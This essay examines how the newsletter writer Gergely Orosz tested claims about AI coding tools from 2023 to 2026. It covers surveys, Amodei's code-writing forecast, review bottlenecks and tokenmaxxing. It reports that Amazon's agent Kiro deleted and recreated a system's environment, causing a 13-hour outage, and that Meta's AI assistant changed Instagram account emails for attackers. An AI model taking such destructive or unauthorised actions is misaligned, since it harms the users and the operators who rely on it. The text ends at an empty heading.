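# Gergely Orosz on AI coding tools

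## Who Gergely Orosz is and how he tests claims about AI tools

Gergely Orosz is a software engineer and author who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter and podcast about how technology companies build software. He spent three years at Skype and four as an engineering manager at Uber, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Leaving big tech to build the #1 technology newsletter*. Between those jobs, he worked at the travel-search firm Skyscanner. Uber laid off about 15% of its staff in 2020, including a quarter of his team, and Orosz left that October to finish a book. He launched the paid newsletter in 2021 and, as he recalled in *More than one million readers* (2025), gave it about an even chance of closing within six months. After six weeks, it had a thousand paying subscribers. It passed one million subscribers in April 2025, including those on the free list, and has tens of thousands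 of paying readers, according to its Substack listing. Of the 2,395 readers who answered a 2024 survey, 85% were software engineers or engineering managers.

The tools Orosz writes about differ in how much they do alone. An AI coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, suggests or explains code through autocomplete or chat while a person writes it. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, carries out a programming task in many steps, editing files and running tests itself. With either tool, an engineer usually submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code that needs approval before anyone merges it. Checking that change is called code review, and traditionally another engineer does it. For most of what he writes about AI, Orosz relies on practitioner evidence, which is what engineers report about tools they use at work, rather than what the tools'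 sellers or the engineers' own executives say.

Orosz thinks AI coding tools are useful, and in April 2023 he warned engineers that by ignoring them they would "likely be handicapping" themselves. He also thinks vendors and executives overstate what the tools can do, and in July 2024 he dismissed start-ups' promises to replace developers as "overheated marketing slogans". He holds engineers responsible for the result, so he advised treating the output of Copilot and ChatGPT as the work of an inexperienced colleague with broad knowledge and little sense of the project. He was long sceptical about how much code AI would write, but in January 2026 he predicted in The Pragmatic Engineer that it would write almost all of it.

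### Reading a vendor's survey

The clearest early example of how Orosz works is his June 2023 reading of a GitHub survey. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells Copilot, so it had an interest in the answers. It hired Wakefield Research to survey 500 US developers in the second half of March 2023, all of them non-managers at companies with 1,000 or more employees. GitHub's chief product officer, Inbal Shani, reported in *Survey reveals AI's impact on the developer experience* that 92% of them used AI coding tools.

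Orosz first looked at who had answered the survey. The published report only outlined the sample and referred anyone who wanted the full methodology to GitHub's press office. So he asked GitHub and set out the missing details in *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools?* All the respondents worked full-time; 32% were full-stack developers, 23% front-end and 17% back-end; 70% were men, and only 6% were under 29. Fortune (2023) took its description of the respondents from him.

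Next he checked GitHub's claim that developers wanted collaboration to be a top measure in performance reviews. He needed to compare the share of developers who wanted their employer to measure it with the share whose employer already did, and GitHub had released both figures for only some categories. For collaboration and communication, 35% wanted it measured and 33% said it already was, a gap of about ten people in a sample of 500. Shani had written that "only 33%" of developers had employers who used the measure, but that is nearly as many as wanted it.

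Orosz called it "problematic" that GitHub had not released the full survey results, and wrote that it felt as though the company was cherry-picking. He was right to present this only as a suspicion, since a company can also have ordinary reasons for withholding tables. He had less support for his doubt that AI tools would lead engineers to collaborate more, because 81% of developers in the same survey expected that they would. The 35% and 33% figures cover what managers measure, so they don't contradict that expectation, though the expectation isn't evidence that collaboration will increase.

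Despite his complaints, Orosz accepted the survey's finding that AI tools were widely used. He knew few developers who had not tried one, but had thought his circle was unrepresentative until the survey persuaded him otherwise. Shani's text sometimes gives 92% as the share using the tools at work and sometimes as the share using them either at work or in their own time. Since 6% used them only outside work, the second reading lowers the share at work to 86%. Orosz missed this ambiguity and repeated the higher figure, though the tools were plainly widespread on either reading.

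He treated a product launch in much the same way in March 2024, when the start-up Cognition Labs presented its agent Devin as "the first AI software engineer". In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Orosz compared the slogan with the company's own test result, which was that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a set of real software issues unaided. He looked on Cognition's website for anything Devin had built and found nothing. Then he asked what the company stood to gain, and suggested that Copilot's dominance left newcomers few ways to win attention other than promising to replace engineers outright. That last step is a guess about motives, but the first two checks don't depend on it.

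### Asking the readers

Orosz also runs his own surveys. For the first, Orosz (2023) put ten questions to people who were using AI coding tools and received 175 responses. Of the respondents, 134 named Copilot as their tool and 39 named ChatGPT, though many in the Copilot group used both. They overwhelmingly said the tools made them more productive, mostly on modest jobs. They used Copilot for autocomplete, tests and repetitive code, and ChatGPT for learning an unfamiliar language or starting a project with no existing code. They were much less happy with how the tools handled complex logic and with whole functions that Copilot wrote in one go. ChatGPT also sometimes made up software interfaces. One senior engineer foresaw "lots of bad code being written faster", which would likely add to technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes slower or riskier.

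The survey's design favored positive answers. It reached users of the tools, and two of its questions assumed that tools had brought gains. One asked where respondents had seen the most gains, and the other asked which earlier tool had brought comparable gains. The answers are a decent guide to what users liked and where they got stuck, but they cannot show how many developers had tried Copilot and given up on it. Orosz was more open than GitHub, however, because he gave his subscribers a link to the raw responses.

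Orosz (2024) reported the next round in *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2024*. It had 211 respondents and corrected part of the problem by inviting people who did not use AI tools. About 62% of respondents were engineers without management duties. ChatGPT and Copilot together received as many mentions as all the other tools combined. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted and agreed with Orosz's conclusion that the tools had "too many upsides for developers to ignore them".

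In *AI Tooling for Software Engineers*, the third part of the series, however, Orosz and the newsletter's researcher, Elin Nilsson (2024), reported that most engineering leaders in that round saw no visible or measurable impact from the tools. They suspected that the impact was real but hard to measure. They may have been right, but the leaders' answers would look the same if the impact had been small. Pressure from their company was the most common reason respondents gave for starting to use AI tools, so every adoption figure, including GitHub's 92%, partly measures what managers have told people to do.

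By 2026 the sample had grown to 906. Orosz (2026) found in *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* that 95% of respondents used AI at least weekly and 55% regularly used coding agents, which only one or two people in the 2024 survey had tried. Claude Code had become the most-used tool eight months after its release. According to a summary by COR Summit, 75% of respondents used AI for at least half of their work. Engineers made up 55% of the sample and engineering leaders 34%, and the median respondent had 11 to 15 years of experience.

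Leaders were more positive about AI than engineers were, but "staff-plus" engineers, the most senior technical grades, used agents the most, at 63%, against 46% of team leads and engineering managers. This is a fair reason to ask engineers as well as their bosses, since the people most enthusiastic about the tools may not be the ones who use them most. People who liked AI also used agents more, and Orosz asked which came first. He leaned towards thinking that sceptics were missing out by not using agents regularly. The survey results are also consistent with the opposite explanation, that people try an agent, find it poor and stop.

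A follow-up in April dealt with the complaints. Orosz (2026) reported in *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* that around 15% of respondents brought up cost. Employers paid most of the bills, commonly $100 to $200 a month per engineer for the larger plans, though some paid no more than $20. Finance teams in Britain and the EU were the most reluctant to pay. For example, the chief executive of one ten-person start-up questioned a bill of £25 a month per engineer. Many respondents expected prices to rise once vendors stopped subsidising their plans.

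Usage limits were the other big complaint. Vendors count usage in tokens, small units of text, and engineers hit their limits by using Anthropic's Opus model for everything or by giving an AI tool a job a simple script could have done. Tokenmaxxing, by contrast, means deliberately using AI more than the work needs to raise one's measured usage. About a quarter of those who hit a limit said they switched to another model or tool. Others bought a bigger plan or began paying by use.

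In their questionnaire, Orosz and Nilsson told readers that most questions were optional, and they asked specifically about costs and usage limits. The 15% therefore measures neither unprompted alarm nor the share of engineers who think the tools are too expensive. Enthusiasm was highest among people Orosz calls "shippers", who thrive on getting software into production quickly, and he remarked that they were also the ones who "hype up" the tools.

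### Where the method is weak

None of these samples is random. The 2026 survey openly invited readers to spend 10 to 15 minutes writing about AI in return for a longer report, so readers with no interest in AI had little reason to respond. The 95% figure therefore describes only the subscribers who chose to answer.

Outside figures suggest which results hold more widely. At a conference Orosz organised in February 2026, Laura Tacho of DX, a company that measures developer productivity, said that 92.6% of developers used AI coding assistants, according to an attendee's account, *The Pragmatic Summit 2026*. That supports the finding of near-universal use. But Tacho put daily use at 44.1% for assistants and 50.5% for agents. Orosz had written that everyone he talked with used AI roughly every day, so his circle is probably ahead of the industry.

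The analytics firm Jellyfish surveyed 636 engineering professionals and also ranked Claude Code first, at 39%, as IT Brew reported in *The most popular AI coding tools right now*. Jellyfish's results differ more from Orosz's lower down the rankings. Google's Gemini Code Assist came second in its survey at 35%, while the two Google tools that Orosz singled out, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, were at around 10% among his readers. The comparison is loose because these are different products, but it is a reason not to treat his rankings as market shares. The rise of agents is more certain, because a jump from one or two people to 507 is too large for a change in who answered to explain.

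Claims from anonymous sources are harder to test. Orosz regards engineers as his peers and tends to avoid executives "well versed in corporate jargon", unless they are still technical. Orosz (2025) interviewed engineers at companies including Anthropic, Google and Amazon for *Software engineering with LLMs in 2025*. People inside companies can also contact him privately by email, direct message or the encrypted app Signal.

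His 2024 coverage of Metamate, Meta's internal AI tool, shows both sides of this. A Meta director, speaking under her own name, praised the tool and said that any sizable company without one was already behind. Unnamed current Meta engineers told Orosz and Nilsson that it did not yet work very well. The engineers had less reason to flatter Meta, and might have said nothing if they had to be named. But readers cannot know how many there were, which teams they worked on or whether they had some grievance, and have to trust Orosz's judgement of them.

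Companies that sell AI coding tools have also sponsored Orosz's podcast. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Past podcast sponsors* lists Augment Code and Codeium, which sell coding assistants, and CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. It also lists DX, the source of Tacho's figures, and Linear, a maker of planning software whose data Orosz has also used. Statsig, a former season sponsor, hosted the February conference, where OpenAI's engineering leaders spoke. By its own account, Statsig had joined OpenAI in 2025.

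In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement*, Orosz promises not to accept payment for writing about a company or having a guest on the podcast. He sells no advertising in the newsletter, uses no affiliate links, pays his own way to company events and holds no shares in publicly traded companies. He stopped investing in start-ups in June 2022, but keeps some earlier stakes, typically of $5,000 to $15,000, and has equity in two companies he advises. He promises to disclose these interests whenever he mentions the companies. Podcast sponsors have no say over an episode and cannot hear it before release. Most of his income comes from subscribers.

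This policy is stricter than it had to be, and it removes the most obvious motive for puffery in the newsletter. But it does not justify his 2024 statement that the business model left the publication "free from bias" on AI tools. His pitch to podcast sponsors is in tension with the policy, since The Pragmatic Engineer offers partnerships of four months or more and wants "listeners and readers to form a relationship with sponsors". Subscription income also gives him a reason to please his readers, most of whom are engineers who may prefer to hear that their skills still matter. None of this shows that a sponsor has influenced what he publishes, and a writer courting the industry would be unlikely to have published the leaders' verdict of no measurable impact. Still, outsiders cannot check whether he keeps to the policy.

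Orosz concedes in the statement that not all his predictions will hold up. He promises to admit it when one fails, as he did over Meta's layoffs in November 2022, and this promise is easier to check than the others.

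## How his view of the tools changed from 2023 to 2026

In January 2026, Orosz made an admission of this kind about how much of the code AI can write. In April 2023 that question had barely come up, and he was more interested in what each tool was good for. He considered ChatGPT useful for learning and quick prototypes, and Copilot for autocomplete. One staff engineer asked ChatGPT about the idioms of new languages, used Copilot for familiar tasks and turned it off for unfamiliar ones. Some respondents listed unfamiliar languages among the areas where Copilot helped most, while others thought it risky to rely on Copilot there.

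Part of the difference came from the models behind the tools. Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3, and Orosz found the newer GPT-4 in ChatGPT much more advanced. He warned that this made the two tools hard to compare directly.

Orosz expected AI to affect the efficiency of software engineering about as much as the World Wide Web had, but he made no comparable claim about the share of code AI would write. His sources described smaller savings. A front-end developer thought the total time saved was marginal, because thinking and design took up most of the job. Willison estimated that Copilot saved him 20% or more of the time he spent writing code.

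Orosz had similar reasons for deciding in July 2024 that the tools had too many upsides to ignore. In the passage that Willison quoted, the upsides were that engineers could switch between programming stacks more easily, start projects faster and become productive sooner in unfamiliar code. AI can do all of that without writing most of the code, so Orosz could recommend the tools warmly and still doubt that they would come to write most of it.

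### The 70% problem

In January 2025 Orosz published *How AI-assisted coding will change software engineering*, a guest post by Addy Osmani, who had been an engineer at Google for 12 years and led developer experience for Chrome. Osmani (2025) argued that non-engineers can get about 70% of the way to a working program surprisingly quickly and then get stuck. They ask the AI to fix a small bug, and it proposes a change that looks reasonable but breaks something else. When they ask it to fix the new problem, two more appear. Unlike an experienced developer, who can reason about the likely cause, they have little choice but to keep asking.

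Osmani thought the same gap separated senior engineers from junior ones. In his original article, *The 70% problem*, he wrote that seniors split generated code into smaller modules, handle the unusual cases the AI missed, add error handling and question the overall design. Juniors more often accept the code as it is and end up with what he called "house of cards code". He concluded that AI tools help experienced developers more than beginners, although he expected the gap to narrow as the tools improved.

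Osmani took the 70% figure from a tweet that matched what he had seen while watching teams work, not from a measurement. It describes how finished a program is, not how much of it AI wrote. AI can write every line of a prototype that is still only 70% ready for real users, so Osmani's argument can hold even if AI writes nearly all the code.

In his own comments below the post, Orosz described coding agents as being in their infancy and said most engineers had not used them extensively. Only one, Devin, was generally available, at $500 a month, and early responses to it were mixed. An agent runs a model many times on the same task, which costs more and takes longer but should give better results. Orosz did not know how much better the results would be, or for which kinds of work, and he called agents a big "unknown" for 2025.

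### What engineers told him in mid-2025

Orosz had a partial answer within six months. Before a keynote at the LDX3 conference in London, he asked engineers at AI tool start-ups, Big Tech companies and other AI start-ups, as well as well-known veteran engineers, how they used the tools.

The highest figures for AI-written code came from companies describing products they sell. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said that Claude Code had written 90% of its own code. The team at Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, put its share at about 95%, and the team at its rival Cursor estimated 40% to 50%. Windsurf counted autocomplete as well as its agent, so the companies may not have been measuring the same thing.

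Engineers in Big Tech were more reserved. Orosz spoke to five at Google, which had built AI into its in-house editor, code review tool and code search. One said the company was cautious because it wanted engineers to trust the tools from the start. Another, who called his own view cynical, said teams were building AI tools partly because that was how they got funding. Around half of the six engineers he spoke to at Amazon really liked the company's assistant, Amazon Q Developer, which had improved that April after an underwhelming launch.

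The two AI start-ups in his account disagreed about the tools. At incident.io, which makes software for handling outages, the whole team regularly used Claude Code. Orosz discloses that he has invested in incident.io. At a biotech company that designs proteins, engineers had tried several tools and kept almost none. They found it faster to write correct code than to review and fix a model's output, and 90% of the comments from an AI code review tool were unhelpful. One engineer wondered whether the company was in "a weird niche". The company asked Orosz not to name it, partly because it felt pressure not to appear anti-AI. If other companies feel the same pressure, failures with AI tools are probably under-reported.

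The veterans impressed Orosz most, because most of them had been sceptical until very recently. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, told him that Claude Code had become "shockingly good", and that a tool that can run its own code and see the results avoids many of the model's mistakes. Willison similarly thought that the previous six months of model improvements had turned agents from a toy into something useful every day. Peter Steinberger, the founder of the document-software company PSPDFKit, claimed that a capable engineer could now produce 10 to 20 times as much as before. Martin Fowler, author of the book *Refactoring*, compared the change to the move from assembly code to high-level languages, except that programmers now had to work with tools whose output varies.

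Orosz (2025) called this last group "independent software engineers" in his keynote slides, *Software engineering with GenAI in 2025*. The label was too generous, since Fowler and another member, Birgitta Böckeler, both worked for the consultancy Thoughtworks. Orosz had also picked the members himself, and several had already appeared on his podcast or in his newsletter. Still, most of them had no coding tool to sell, and Ronacher had publicly changed his mind.

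To put the interviews in context, Orosz cited a study of 38,000 developers by DX, in which he is an investor and adviser. Only half of the developers used AI tools at least once a week, and he told his audience that most of the stories they had just heard came from above the median. He described a step change in how engineers build software and urged everyone to experiment with agents, but he did not forecast that AI would write most of the code.

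### The January 2026 reversal

In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026), Orosz described using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over the winter break to work on features he had put off for months. These mid-sized tasks included a way for larger companies to manage group subscriptions and changes to the admin panel he had built for his newsletter. He was surprised by how well the models did. He deployed a few hundred lines of code by prompting the model, reviewing the output, checking that the tests passed and prompting again.

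He then did the same from his phone while travelling. He connected Claude Code to his code on GitHub and typed instructions into the Claude app. Claude opened pull requests, GitHub ran the tests that Claude could not run itself, and Orosz reviewed and merged the changes. He acknowledged that the work was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the business logic. Those conditions are close to ideal for an agent, because the tests would probably catch a mistake, and any they missed would do little harm.

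By then he had stopped writing code by hand. Claude Code generated everything he committed, and when he disliked the result he prompted again instead of fixing it himself. Even in code he knew well, he found prompting at least as quick as editing. He still opened his editor now and then, because he liked to know that he could do the work.

A few hundred lines on his own website were thin evidence for a whole industry, so Orosz looked for others who had reached the same view. He first cited engineers at Google, Vercel and Amp, but noted that these companies sell AI developer tools. He therefore also cited David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, and Adam Wathan, who created the design toolkit Tailwind CSS. Neither had a reason to favor a vendor, and Heinemeier Hansson said that improved models had reversed his position on AI.

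The most widely shared change of mind was Andrej Karpathy's. Karpathy co-founded OpenAI but had not been involved with it for years, and Orosz regarded him as a candid critic of AI tools. On a podcast in October 2025, Karpathy called coding tools overhyped, but by 26 December he had thoroughly revised that view. His reversal is stronger evidence than praise from a lifelong enthusiast, because he had recently tried the same kind of tool and found it lacking. But the people who changed their minds read one another, and many of them were trying the same new models over the same holiday, so their accounts are not fully independent.

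Orosz identified the models released in November and December, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, as the tipping point. Interviews in LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) support his view but suggest more than one cause. Willison credited reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful results. This works well on code because a computer can check whether a program compiles. He was most impressed that the new models could keep calling other tools for hours without getting worse. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, added that people had learned to use the models better and had put better tooling and safeguards around them. If she is right, some of the improvement that engineers noticed in December had built up over months.

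### Did Amodei's forecast come true?

In the same article, Orosz admitted that he, like many others, had doubted a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, but he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

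Orosz wrote that the forecast "came to pass in December", when Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his contributions to the product that month. Orosz conceded that outsiders could not check this, because Claude Code is closed source, and that Cherny had a reason to show off the product. He still believed the claim because he had talked with Cherny and trusted him, and it matched his own experience.

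Even if Cherny's figure is right, it covers only one developer, and December was three months after Amodei's deadline. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to measure the share of AI-written code across Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), just over seven months after the forecast. It counted lines engineers had merged into shared code and relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so its figure is an informed estimate. ShiftMag reported an industry-wide figure that Laura Tacho of DX gave at Orosz's conference in February 2026.

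| Whose code | When | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product, Claude Code | Mid-2025 | 90% | Krieger, in Orosz |
| Anthropic as a whole | About October 2025 | Roughly 50% | Redwood Research |
| One developer, Cherny | December 2025 | 100% | Cherny, in Orosz |
| Orosz's own projects | January 2026 | 90% or more | Orosz |
| The industry | February 2026 | Over 25% | Tacho, in ShiftMag |

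Amodei spoke of "the code" without limiting it to Anthropic, and as a forecast for the whole industry, this was badly wrong. Eleven months later, the industry was at less than a third of the level he had expected within six months. The forecast was wrong even if he meant only Anthropic. He later told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research found that AI wrote around 90% of the code in only a minority of Anthropic's teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that engineers run once and throw away, but few people would understand the forecast that way.

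Orosz therefore conceded too much. If one team's product is enough to confirm Amodei's forecast, it had already come true in mid-2025, when Orosz published Krieger's figure; otherwise, Cherny's experience in December doesn't confirm it either. Orosz had been right to doubt Amodei's timing. He had better reason to give up his doubt that AI could write almost all of a working engineer's code, because by January it was writing his own code.

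### Where engineers still write code by hand

Orosz's forecast in January was narrower than the title of his article. He assumed that during 2026 the tools would become good enough to generate 90% or more of the code "for many devs and teams". He thought this was most likely at start-ups still looking for a market, which can throw work away, and in greenfield projects, which have no existing code to understand or preserve. In late February, he recalled in The Pragmatic Engineer that he had predicted AI would write almost all code from then on. The January version is easier to defend because it allows for teams that the tools don't suit.

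Orosz wrote that the tools would not work well enough in some existing codebases and that some developers would choose not to rely on them. Large refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, could still go wrong, so teams would need good ways to check the result. His April 2023 issue had included a prediction that people would skip reviews more often as the tools improved, and Steinberger, a respected engineer, had since stopped reading the code that AI generated for his new project. Orosz accepted this for prototypes, but he thought engineers still had to read the code when they extended mature software or needed to avoid security problems.

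At his February conference, Orosz met an embedded engineer, who programs the small computers built into other devices. The engineer worked in Assembly and C and still wrote more code by hand than with agents. In January, Orosz had named C as a language that models seemed to handle well, citing Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database. Both reports can be true, because a model may handle C well in general and still struggle with a particular device or codebase. Orosz noted that models do well where they have plenty of training data, and his own tools, which included TypeScript, React and Postgres, are among the most widely used in web development. His experience is therefore a better guide to web development than to embedded work.

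### Whether scepticism lasted too long

In August 2026 Orosz released a podcast episode titled *Stop being skeptical about AI for development*, with Charity Majors, Honeycomb's chief technology officer. Majors had been a sceptic. In her essay *My (hypothetical) SRECon26 keynote* (2026), excerpted by the website Conffab, she recalled that in early 2025 she had thought of AI as a "slop-happy toddler" loose in the codebase. She thought it would have been hard to foresee how soon AI-generated code would improve. She wrote that "skepticism was reasonable for a time, and then it was not," and that she felt like the last person to catch on.

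She was less sure when she changed her mind, and the essay places it at some unknown point in 2025. An unofficial summary of the episode, *Charity Majors on trust accounting for AI-written code*, places the change late that year, when Opus 4.5 came out, but adds that she credited the software built around the models more than the models themselves. Her colleague Fong-Jones has a similar view.

The criticism that Orosz was late does not fit him very well. He recommended the tools from 2023, reported in mid-2025 that agents had become far more capable, and changed his mind about the share of code written by AI within weeks of the release of the models he considered decisive. He could perhaps have moved six months earlier, when Ronacher and Steinberger did, but half of the developers in the DX study were then not using AI even weekly, and the biotech engineers still found it faster to write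 the code themselves.

According to the summary, Majors argued that a team that ships code nobody has read must earn back the lost trust through tests, safeguards and close monitoring of the running software. Honeycomb sells monitoring, so by Orosz's usual test she had an interest in that conclusion, though the advice is sensible. In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that the sceptics were "also not wrong" about the danger of shipping code faster than engineers can read it. On the podcast, she observed that whether people are enthusiasts or sceptics tends to depend on whether they have to respond when a system fails. According to the same summary, Orosz offered evidence for the sceptics' view, pointing to a recent run of serious outages at Meta and saying that engineers at other companies were quietly reporting the same.

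## Whether writing code faster makes teams faster

By January 2026 Orosz had accepted that models could write nearly all of his code, but he still doubted that a team producing more code gets more done. This became his main disagreement with AI enthusiasts. He had already written in July 2025, in *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, that time saved on coding "doesn't automatically translate into higher productivity". In March 2026, in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, he linked heavy use of agents to more outages, sloppier software and slower delivery. On stage that spring he told swyx, founder of the AI Engineer conferences, that individuals were certainly more productive but that teams were a "big question mark", according to the transcript in AI Engineer's *Software Engineering + AI* (2026).

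### Why review becomes the bottleneck

An engineer with an agent can open more and longer pull requests, but colleagues still have to review them and have no more hours in the week to do it. The team can let changes wait for review, which means users gain little from the faster coding, or reviewers can skim, which lets bugs they would once have caught reach users.

A hypothetical team of five engineers opens 20 pull requests a week. A careful review takes an hour, and the team has 24 hours a week for reviewing, so it reviews them all. After adopting agents, the engineers open 40 pull requests a week, and because these are longer, a careful review takes an hour and a half. Reviewing them all would now take 60 hours. If the team insists on careful review, it can only get through 16 a week, so it releases less than it used to and the queue grows by 24 every week.

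Suppose the team instead merges those 24 pull requests without reading them. If one pull request in ten contains a serious fault and a careful review catches three faults out of four, the number of faults reaching users rises from one every two weeks, before the team used agents, to almost three a week. Output has doubled, but more than five times as many faults reach users, even though the agents' code is no worse than the engineers' own.

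Reviewing all 40 pull requests would take the team another 36 hours a week, or about seven per engineer. If agents save each engineer more than seven hours of writing code, the team can review everything and still have time left over, provided the engineers spend the saved hours reviewing, not prompting for more code.

The best evidence of this at real companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton, who studied 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could separate the tools' effects from general trends. Assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

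That looks more like a growing review queue than reviewers skimming code. Reviewers who comment more are still doing their job, at least at firms that use Jellyfish, which supplied the data. The firms may still have gained something, even if faster coding only partly translated into faster teams.

### Faults that reached users

Orosz wrote the March article after losing his patience with Claude's website. The page displayed a text box before it had loaded his subscription details. When they arrived about a second later, the box reset and erased whatever he had typed. He found that this happened to every paying customer on every visit. Anthropic fixed it three days after his complaint spread online. Since Claude Code generated around 80% of the company's code, Orosz assumed it had written much of the website too. He may be right, but engineers shipped bugs like this long before AI. The case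 shows most clearly that nobody at Anthropic had checked the page as a customer would see it.

Orosz relied on the Financial Times for his account of Amazon. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in the retail business and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. At Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, engineers had let its agent, Kiro, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, and a cost calculator for customers was down for 13 hours. Orosz said in his introduction that Amazon's own agents had caused the leap in retail outages, which goes further than the note, where AI was one of several factors.

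Orosz wrote that if he deletes two lines of code and the server crashes, the fault is his and not the text editor's. By the same reasoning, an engineer who lets an agent run without guardrails is responsible for the damage. The comparison is a little unfair to the engineer, because a text editor never deletes anything on its own. Orosz partly conceded this by adding that engineers learn the hard way how agents cause havoc, and that companies like Amazon push staff to use them for as much work as possible. A manager who sets that kind of target surely shares the responsibility.

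Orosz criticized how Uber measured productivity. The company found that "power users", who use agents on at least 20 days a month, submit 52% more pull requests than engineers who use AI less. That figure doesn't measure the quality of those changes or what they achieved, and engineers who were already prolific may have started using agents earlier. Yet Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said heavy users' productivity was changing in a way he had never seen before. Orosz told swyx that from outside he could not see many more features coming out of Uber. The company was rebuilding its internal tools, including a review system that sorts changes by risk so that engineers can concentrate on the dangerous ones.

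Orosz also cited Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode and so had a reason to promote such tools. Raad warned that agents lower the bar for what a team releases, discourage it from tidying its code and don't make the team faster.

### Tokenmaxxing

Some of the extra output is work that nobody needed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's list of early stories, Orosz first reported on tokenmaxxing on 16 April 2026, four weeks before the Financial Times found Amazon staff doing it.

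Managers at Meta told Orosz that performance reviews took token usage into account. The number meant little alone, but it could reinforce what managers already thought. An engineer with little impact and low usage was "clearly not even trying", as Orosz put it, while one with great impact and high usage looked like an innovator. Engineers so tried to stay out of the bottom quarter or half of the ranking that some asked an agent to summarise documentation they could have read themselves, even though it answered badly. Meta took down its leaderboard after an embarrassing article, but the habit continued because people suspected that someone was still tracking their usage.

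Microsoft employees complained to Orosz that colleagues were running agents to build "junk" and push their numbers up. At Salesforce, staff could look up how much anyone had spent on AI, and Orosz recalled a minimum target of about $175 a month, though he wasn't sure. He compared this to an earlier fashion for counting lines of code, a number engineers also learned to inflate.

These accounts come from unnamed employees, and Orosz said his contacts did not represent all of Meta, so the accounts don't show how common tokenmaxxing is. But they are a reason to distrust usage figures from any company that rewards usage. Code generated to raise those figures also takes up a reviewer's time if anyone submits it.

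### The Instagram failure

In early June 2026 Orosz opened Craft Conference in Budapest with a keynote called "Slow down to speed up". That week he had told subscribers in *Ideas* that developers were generating at least twice as much code as six months earlier. His main example in the talk was an incident at Meta two days before. Meta's AI assistant would change the email address on any Instagram account for anyone who asked, and attackers used this to take over several prominent accounts, including Barack Obama's.

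Orosz reports in *Slow down to speed up* that engineers at Meta told him AI had both written and reviewed the faulty code. They also blamed layoffs and a decision to move people from the Integrity teams, whose job was to prevent this sort of abuse, to labelling data for AI. The engineers were well placed to know about the staffing, but they were angry about it, and their word is weaker evidence than an incident report from Meta would be. Even if they are right on every point, several things went wrong at once, and a fully staffed security team might have caught the fault whether a person or AI wrote the code.

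### Checking the output figures

Orosz supported the keynote with figures from Cursor and from Linear, which sponsors his podcast. He gave more figures in an autumn keynote, "The state of the tech industry in 2026", which Van Eyck (2026) summarised in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*. Several of his figures are lower, or measure something narrower, in other accounts of the data.

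| What grew | Orosz's figure | Figure with its units |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from teams with agents | 5 times in two years | About 3 times: from 21 to 65 opened per customer workspace per week (Linear) |
| Code written by Cursor users | 2.5 times in 18 months | 2.4 times: from about 3,600 to 8,600 lines per developer per week (Cursor, in Hyrax) |
| Size of pull requests | 3 times in 18 months | 2.5 times, in lines added at the 75th percentile (Cursor, in Hyrax) |
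| Agents' share of GitHub pull requests | More than humans' in August 2026 | 17% in March, above 40% in September (GitHub, in EconoTimes) |

In *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026), Linear counted the pull requests that teams opened, not those they merged. The two counts can differ widely. According to Cursor, teams merged only 59% to 67% of the pull requests its cloud agents opened in June 2026, depending on the length of the conversation. Linear also counted per workspace, not per engineer, so a customer could show growth just by hiring more people. Still, workspaces without an agent went only from 8 to 10 pull requests a week, and hiring is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and workspaces with one. Linear acknowledged that it could not tell whether the extra output had benefited any business. It also found that people were spending more time on product work.

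The amount of code people generate with Cursor varies widely around the average. The median user generates about 700 lines a week, the 90th percentile about 9,000 and the top 1% at least 30,000, Orosz reported in *The Pulse*. He asked whether the top group also produced 45 times as many bugs and whether its software added much business value, but Cursor's data was not enough to answer either question.

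Orosz was less careful with the figure that mattered most to his argument. He reported that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step had risen from 10% to around 40% in a month, but he put this under a heading about almost half of AI changes skipping manual review. The figure measures the share of developers, not the share of changes. A commit also comes before a pull request, so a colleague may still read the code before anyone merges it.

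The GitHub figures are harder to reconcile, because agents cannot have overtaken humans in August and then started only a little over 40% of pull requests in September unless Orosz and GitHub were counting different things. GitHub's figure is more likely to be right for its own site, and it still shows a very fast rise. Van Eyck took from the keynote that code review had largely become a rubber stamp at five to ten times the old volume, which fits the Instagram story better than it fits the Harvard data.

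All these companies sell products for software teams, and most benefit if customers believe everyone else is speeding up. They agree on the direction but not on the amount. In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, DX found a smaller rise in pull request size, from a median of 44 lines to 72 in a year. DX also warned that its data on AI-written code showed little about quality.

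### METR's experiments

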